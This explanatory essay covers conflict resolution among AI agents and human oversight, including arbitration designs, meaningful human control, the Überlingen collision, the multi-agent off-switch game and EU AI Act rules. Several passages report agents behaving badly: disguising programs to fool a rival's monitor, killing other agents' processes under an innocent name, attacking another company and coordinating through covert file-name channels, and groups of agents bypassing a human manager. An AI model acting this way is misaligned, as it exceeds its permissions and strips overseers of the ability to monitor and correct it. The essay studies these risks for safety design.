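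Hearing both sides gives a judge some protection against a confident but mistaken adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a smaller model judged factual claims much less accurately after a single adviser confidently argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was more stable when two debaters opposed each other. But more discussion isn't always better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes debates among models in which agents with a dominant tone drew the others towards plausible but false conclusions.

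Language models may be better suited to disputes about facts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputed bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events and holders of a digital token vote on contested results. Advanced models with access to public information closely matched the final decisions. But an arbiter can look up whether an event happened, not whether Alice's work matters more than Bob's.

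One way to limit the damage is to let the language model rule only on some disputes. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes a smart home in which the agent responsible for safety always wins. A language model rules on other conflicts. If it fails, the system compares the agents' past performance, with a fixed rule as the last resort. This protects the household's safety from a persuasive agent, but the fixed rule does not correct a poor ruling by the model.

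### A design in three parts

Janz and colleagues propose a three-part design. First, rules on permissions, prohibitions and priorities exclude unacceptable actions. Agents or a coordinator then choose among the remaining actions, using a mechanism that suits the type of conflict. Finally, the system tests the chosen actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before carrying them out. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to the last settings that worked and alerts an operator.

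For the second part, the draft matches mechanisms to its types of conflict, dividing soft contradictions into two:

| Conflict | Suitable mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | A coordinator's decision, refusal and renegotiation, or precedence |
| Soft contradiction between aims | Scoring the aims on a common scale, negotiation, or argumentation |
| Soft contradiction over a scarce resource | Markets, fixed shares, priority queues, or constraint optimisation |
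| Ordering conflict | Checks before execution, sequencing, priority, or constraint optimisation |
| Clash of effects | Trials on a digital twin, joint analysis and decision, or checks afterwards |
| Clash with standing policy | Rules on permitted actions, argumentation, restating the policy as a goal, or precedence |

In argumentation, agents give reasons for and against each option, and the system works out which reasons defeat which. In constraint optimisation, a program searches for the combination of actions with the lowest total penalty for violating the agents' requirements.

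Janz and colleagues apply the design to their example of the mobile network, where enlarging one service harms its neighbour. Rules would set a minimum quality and a maximum capacity for each service. A program would then choose one plan for the whole change, weighing each service's revenue and possible penalties. The digital twin could reveal the harm to the neighbouring service before real users noticed it, if the simulation was accurate and fast enough.

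Janz and colleagues report no test of the complete design in their draft. They also leave open what happens when the combined mechanisms conflict. Repetition is another unsolved problem, since a market that rewards honesty in a single round may reward manipulation when the same agents meet repeatedly and learn from earlier rounds. They cite research finding that monitoring alone does not discourage such manipulation, whereas binding commitments and competition between providers can remove the incentive. They also warn that anyone who can influence the arguments or preferences agents exchange could steer the result, and recommend human review of consequential decisions.

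## When does each approach keep people in control?

Designers can tell agents to ask a person before any consequential step, but the person's answer may make little difference. If two agents spend an hour negotiating a plan and a reviewer has ten seconds to judge it, the reviewer can do little except approve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having somebody "in the loop" does not put people in control. They wrote mainly about weapons, but meant their account to cover self-driving cars and other machines too.

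### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control, and a system must meet both. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change with the human reasons and the facts that matter in the situation. They illustrate a failure with a program that told photos of wolves from photos of huskies, apparently without mistakes. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A priority order that puts every job labelled "security" first can fail the same way, because it responds to the label and not to the harm a delay would do.

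The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one person who designed or used the system and understood what it could do. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Likewise, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome.

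Fixed rules tend to do better on tracing, while negotiation has more potential on tracking. A coin toss for the first turn on a machine is easy to trace to whoever chose that method, but its result doesn't depend on anyone's reasons for wanting to go first. Two negotiating agents may take detailed account of Alice's deadline and Bob's bonus, yet reach a deal that no person chose or understood.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons should count. A system can be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, even if it ignores those of its operator. It can also pursue bad aims while under meaningful human control.

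For conflicts between agents, the two conditions lead to five practical tests:

| Can people... | If the earlier claim wins | If the agents negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| set the outcome beforehand? | Yes, for every such conflict at once | Only by limiting what the agents may agree to |
| foresee it? | Yes, once they know which agent claimed first | Roughly at best |
| follow it? | Yes, from a time and a name in a log | If the messages are readable and few enough |
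| stop it? | Only if they can revoke a claim that takes effect immediately | Until the agents act on their deal |
| change it later? | They can rewrite the rule for future conflicts | They can change the agents' instructions, with less certain effect |

Neither approach guarantees that people can undo what an agent has already done.

### Checking a rule before it acts

People can often check a rule before any agent uses it, as with the TraceFix protocols. With negotiation, they can only test the agents on sample conflicts, and the next conversation may go differently.

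A check of this kind shows whether a rule works as its authors intended, but not whether they chose well. Suppose a team ranks security repairs above everything else in the month before an audit. A year later, the audit is over and the people who wanted the ranking have left, but it may still be used to decide conflicts they never considered. If the rule expired on a set date unless someone renewed it, the team would have to look at it again.

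People also can't supervise fast rules case by case. The mobile-network program described earlier chose new settings every tenth of a second, so an operator could object to its rules but not to any single decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An operator would similarly need a way to enter a hypothetical conflict and see how the arbitration rule would settle it.

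### What a transcript leaves out

Negotiating agents can consider a reason that no rule-maker foresaw, but only if one of them raises it and the others listen. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Someone reading such a discussion could find an orderly argument for the wrong choice and no sign of the missing facts.

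The reader may also lack the time to read a negotiation. The two coding agents in CooperBench that misunderstood each other about "CA" and "ca" exchanged more than 3,000 words over one small function. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes about twelve and a half minutes. Reading fifty such exchanges a day would take more than ten hours.

Messages may misstate the agents' reasons too. In Anthropic's experiment with three incompatible tasks, an agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent had a script that killed other agents' programs, and gave it an innocent name to make it look like a health monitor. Someone who looked only at the server might have missed the disguise, but both agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, where a person with access could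 have seen them.

That advantage may not last. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that when agents are trained to work in teams, limits on tokens and turns reward terse messages, which people may find harder to interpret. Agents could also learn to hide bad behaviour better if they are penalised whenever a monitor detects it.

A log covers only the channels that people think to record. Anderson describes how agents at OpenAI attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation and coordinated through file names in an internal software store. OpenAI once cleared these messages without noticing what they were, and the agents set up the channel again. The incident shows that agents can find a channel nobody gave them, but it is poor evidence of how well monitoring works, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring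 for these evaluations.

Even a complete and accurate transcript doesn't help if the agents had no authority to make the deal, as in the contest for the fastest program. A principal can reduce this risk by giving an agent a mandate. Alice might allow her agent to accept a delay of up to two hours but not to drop the repair. Software can enforce a limit in hours much more easily than an instruction to concede nothing important.

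Without a mandate, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that in groups of people and agents above a certain level of combined autonomy, responsibility cannot be fully assigned if two rules apply. Nobody can be held responsible for something they did not help cause, or held more responsible than their knowledge of the outcome supports. For example, if three people contributed to a deal and each understood enough to be responsible for a fifth of it, together they are responsible for 60%, and nobody is responsible for the other 40%.

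A company could close this gap by holding one owner responsible for every deal, regardless of what that person knew. The proof does not rule this out, because this arrangement drops the second restriction. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven caution that holding people responsible for what they could not control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Giving people the power to intervene adds a second source of orders, which may contradict the first. This happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet.

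An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried an automatic collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their systems communicate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The orders came in this sequence:

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
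3. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS.
4. Both aircraft descended into each other, and all 71 people died.

TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so the controller did not know that they contradicted the order for the Tupolev to descend. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, they would also have missed each other. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

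German investigators found that the rules and manuals of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

A human override therefore needs a fixed rank as much as any agent does. Aviation ranked the automatic system above the controller, who had less information and no time to get it. People still control the system, because they chose the ranking and can revise it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, some policies also let a pilot overrule the system, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously doing so.

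With slower agents, a person's order can usually take priority, but it has to reach everyone it affects. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents have agreed that hers goes first, and Bob's manager then tells his agent to start at once. If nobody tells Alice's agent, both agents will change the same files. The manager's order should go through the program that records the agents' claims, so that the program revokes Alice's agent's claim before granting one to Bob's.

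### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An override also works only if the agents are willing to obey it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The best-known argument for expecting agents to be corrigible comes from the off-switch game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, an agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or forbid the action.

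Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on how often the person judges correctly:

| Person judges correctly | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 7 | 4 |
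| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 |

In this example, the agent waits if the person is right more than 70% of the time, because the agent is 70% confident in its own plan. But if the agent lost more than 1 point by asking, it would not consult a person who is right 80% of the time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a LessWrong post about a closely related model, argues that the incentive to defer can be removed by small changes to three assumptions: that the game happens only once, that the person is rational, and that asking for feedback carries no penalty.

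*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents and finds that agents that would wait when alone may refuse to wait when they are in a group. In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it.

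Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes. When two options differ in value by 1, the manager picks the better one 73% of the time.

If one agent has scrapped its campaign, the other prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. The table gives what the agents expect if neither scraps its campaign, with the first agent's value first:

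| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the second agent asks the manager, the first does slightly better by launching, because asking would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second also does better by launching, since it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each expects less than if both had asked.

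A perfect manager would remove the problem, because it could always choose what the agent would have done or something better, so an agent would never lose by asking. The problem also disappears if the total value is just the sum of the two actions' values. Agrawal and colleagues proved that in this case any number of agents that are corrigible alone are corrigible together.

But a small departure from simple addition can be enough to break this result. An agent in the model prefers waiting to acting or switching off as long as the value it expects from its action is no further from zero than this limit:

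(standard deviation of the value)² ÷ (2 × β)

β is higher when the person errs more often. With a standard deviation of 1 and β of 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 from its action will wait. If doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects its action to add 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it stops waiting.

The advertising example is a close case, because each agent alone preferred asking by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report that the effect also appears with many other ways of combining the agents' values, and call it the norm rather than an exception. But they assume a single principal and agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. The agents also calculate expected values exactly, which language models may not do. The proof shows that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but not how often real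 agents do.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The example uses invented numbers. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if neither does. If only one system waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system therefore does best by doing what the other does, and acting has the higher expected value only if the other system is more than two-thirds likely to act. In this case, being able to verify that the other system will wait could keep both under human control.

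An enforced rule would help in both examples. The agents could bypass the marketing manager only because they could launch campaigns without permission. If the advertising software blocks every launch the manager has not approved, an agent's preference for acting no longer matters. Negotiation might help too. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could let agents coordinate on waiting, but warn that agents might also misrepresent their intentions.

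The OpenAI incident involved a different group effect. According to Anderson, one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were, and there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. Anderson adds that the agents may have been looking for ways to cheat before they found each other.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring and in medical devices. A coding agent like Alice's would usually fall outside this category. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

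- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

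These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

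The article covers most of the five tests, but it applies to one system at a time. Even if two companies' agents each had a stop button and a trained overseer, the article would not determine which overseer prevails when the agents conflict. It is also unclear what counts as a safe state when agents share resources. An agent that halts while holding a lock blocks any other agent that needs it, so stopping the agent safely also requires releasing its locks and undoing any half-finished changes.

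Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on providers and doing too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An overseer who has to clear fifty disputes in a morning may approve them unread despite knowing about the bias.

### When should agents call a person?

Escalation gives a person the final decision, but people have limited time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore treats oversight as a scarce resource and examines when to use it. A simple version of the calculation is that agents should ask if:

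(agents' error rate − person's error rate) × harm of an error > cost of asking

Suppose a person gets 5% of disputes wrong and each request costs 2, counting both the person's time and the delay. Agents should then ask if their own error rate exceeds these limits:

| Harm of an error | Ask if the agents' error rate is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 200 | 6% |

Agents may not know their own error rate, and an agent can overstate its confidence to avoid review. It is safer to have software decide which cases a person reviews, based on facts it can check, such as whether an action spends money, deletes data or affects another principal's files. This test is itself a fixed rule, and it will sometimes send trivial cases to a person and let serious ones through.

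Too many requests cause long delays before they exceed what the reviewer can handle. Suppose one person needs five minutes per dispute on average, so twelve an hour is the most that person can settle. If disputes arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula for queues gives these average waits before the reviewer even starts on a case:

| Disputes per hour | Average wait |
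|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit |

A reviewer can shorten the queue by deciding faster, but will probably make more mistakes. If the reviewer's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, agents facing a harm of 20 should ask only when their own error rate is above 30%. Hasty review also gives an agent less reason to wait in the off-switch game, where doubling β halves the limit within which the agent defers.

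Human attention is also a shared resource, so the queue for it needs its own rule. As with machines and files, that rule will either ignore urgency or give agents a reason to exaggerate it. Teams can also reduce the number of requests. If reviewers have settled the same kind of conflict the same way twenty times, they could turn that answer into a rule and spend their time on new disputes.

Agents also need to know what to do while they wait for a person to answer. In the truces where Anthropic's agents stopped and asked for a human, the program stayed unchanged, which was safe because the old version still worked. But leaving a security error in place overnight may be worse than letting either agent proceed, so a sensible default depends on the task. Agents might continue with anything they can undo, or the system might apply a priority order until someone answers. An arbiter program can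 settle routine cases, but somebody must decide which cases are routine.

### Who decides when principals disagree?

All this assumes that the agents know whom to ask. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even a single agent may serve its developer, the company that deploys it, an operator and a user, whose interests can conflict. Choosing among them is partly a governance question that no technical method can settle. The paper also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody, including people with malicious aims.

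Who can stop an agent matters as soon as two principals, such as Alice and Bob, compete. If Alice's agent stops whenever anyone tells it to, Bob can win every dispute by stopping it, but if it obeys only Alice, he can't stop it even when it is about to destroy his work. One compromise is to let either of them pause both agents briefly, but require an agreed decision-maker to choose which agent continues. This removes most of the advantage Bob would gain by stopping only Alice's agent, though he could still delay her agent's work with repeated pauses.

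Asking both principals also fails to resolve the disagreement. If either can approve a plan alone, whoever answers first decides, which brings back the race to claim first. If both must approve, each can block the other, and whoever is content with the status quo has the advantage. If the files stay unchanged for a week, Bob loses little, but Alice's security error remains.

When agents inside one company conflict, a shared manager can decide what happens. Separate organisations have to name an arbitrator before their agents start work, set a deadline for the arbitrator to answer, and choose a default in case no answer comes. They also need to agree on who may replace the arbitrator and change the default, because a party that can do so alone during a dispute can choose its outcome.
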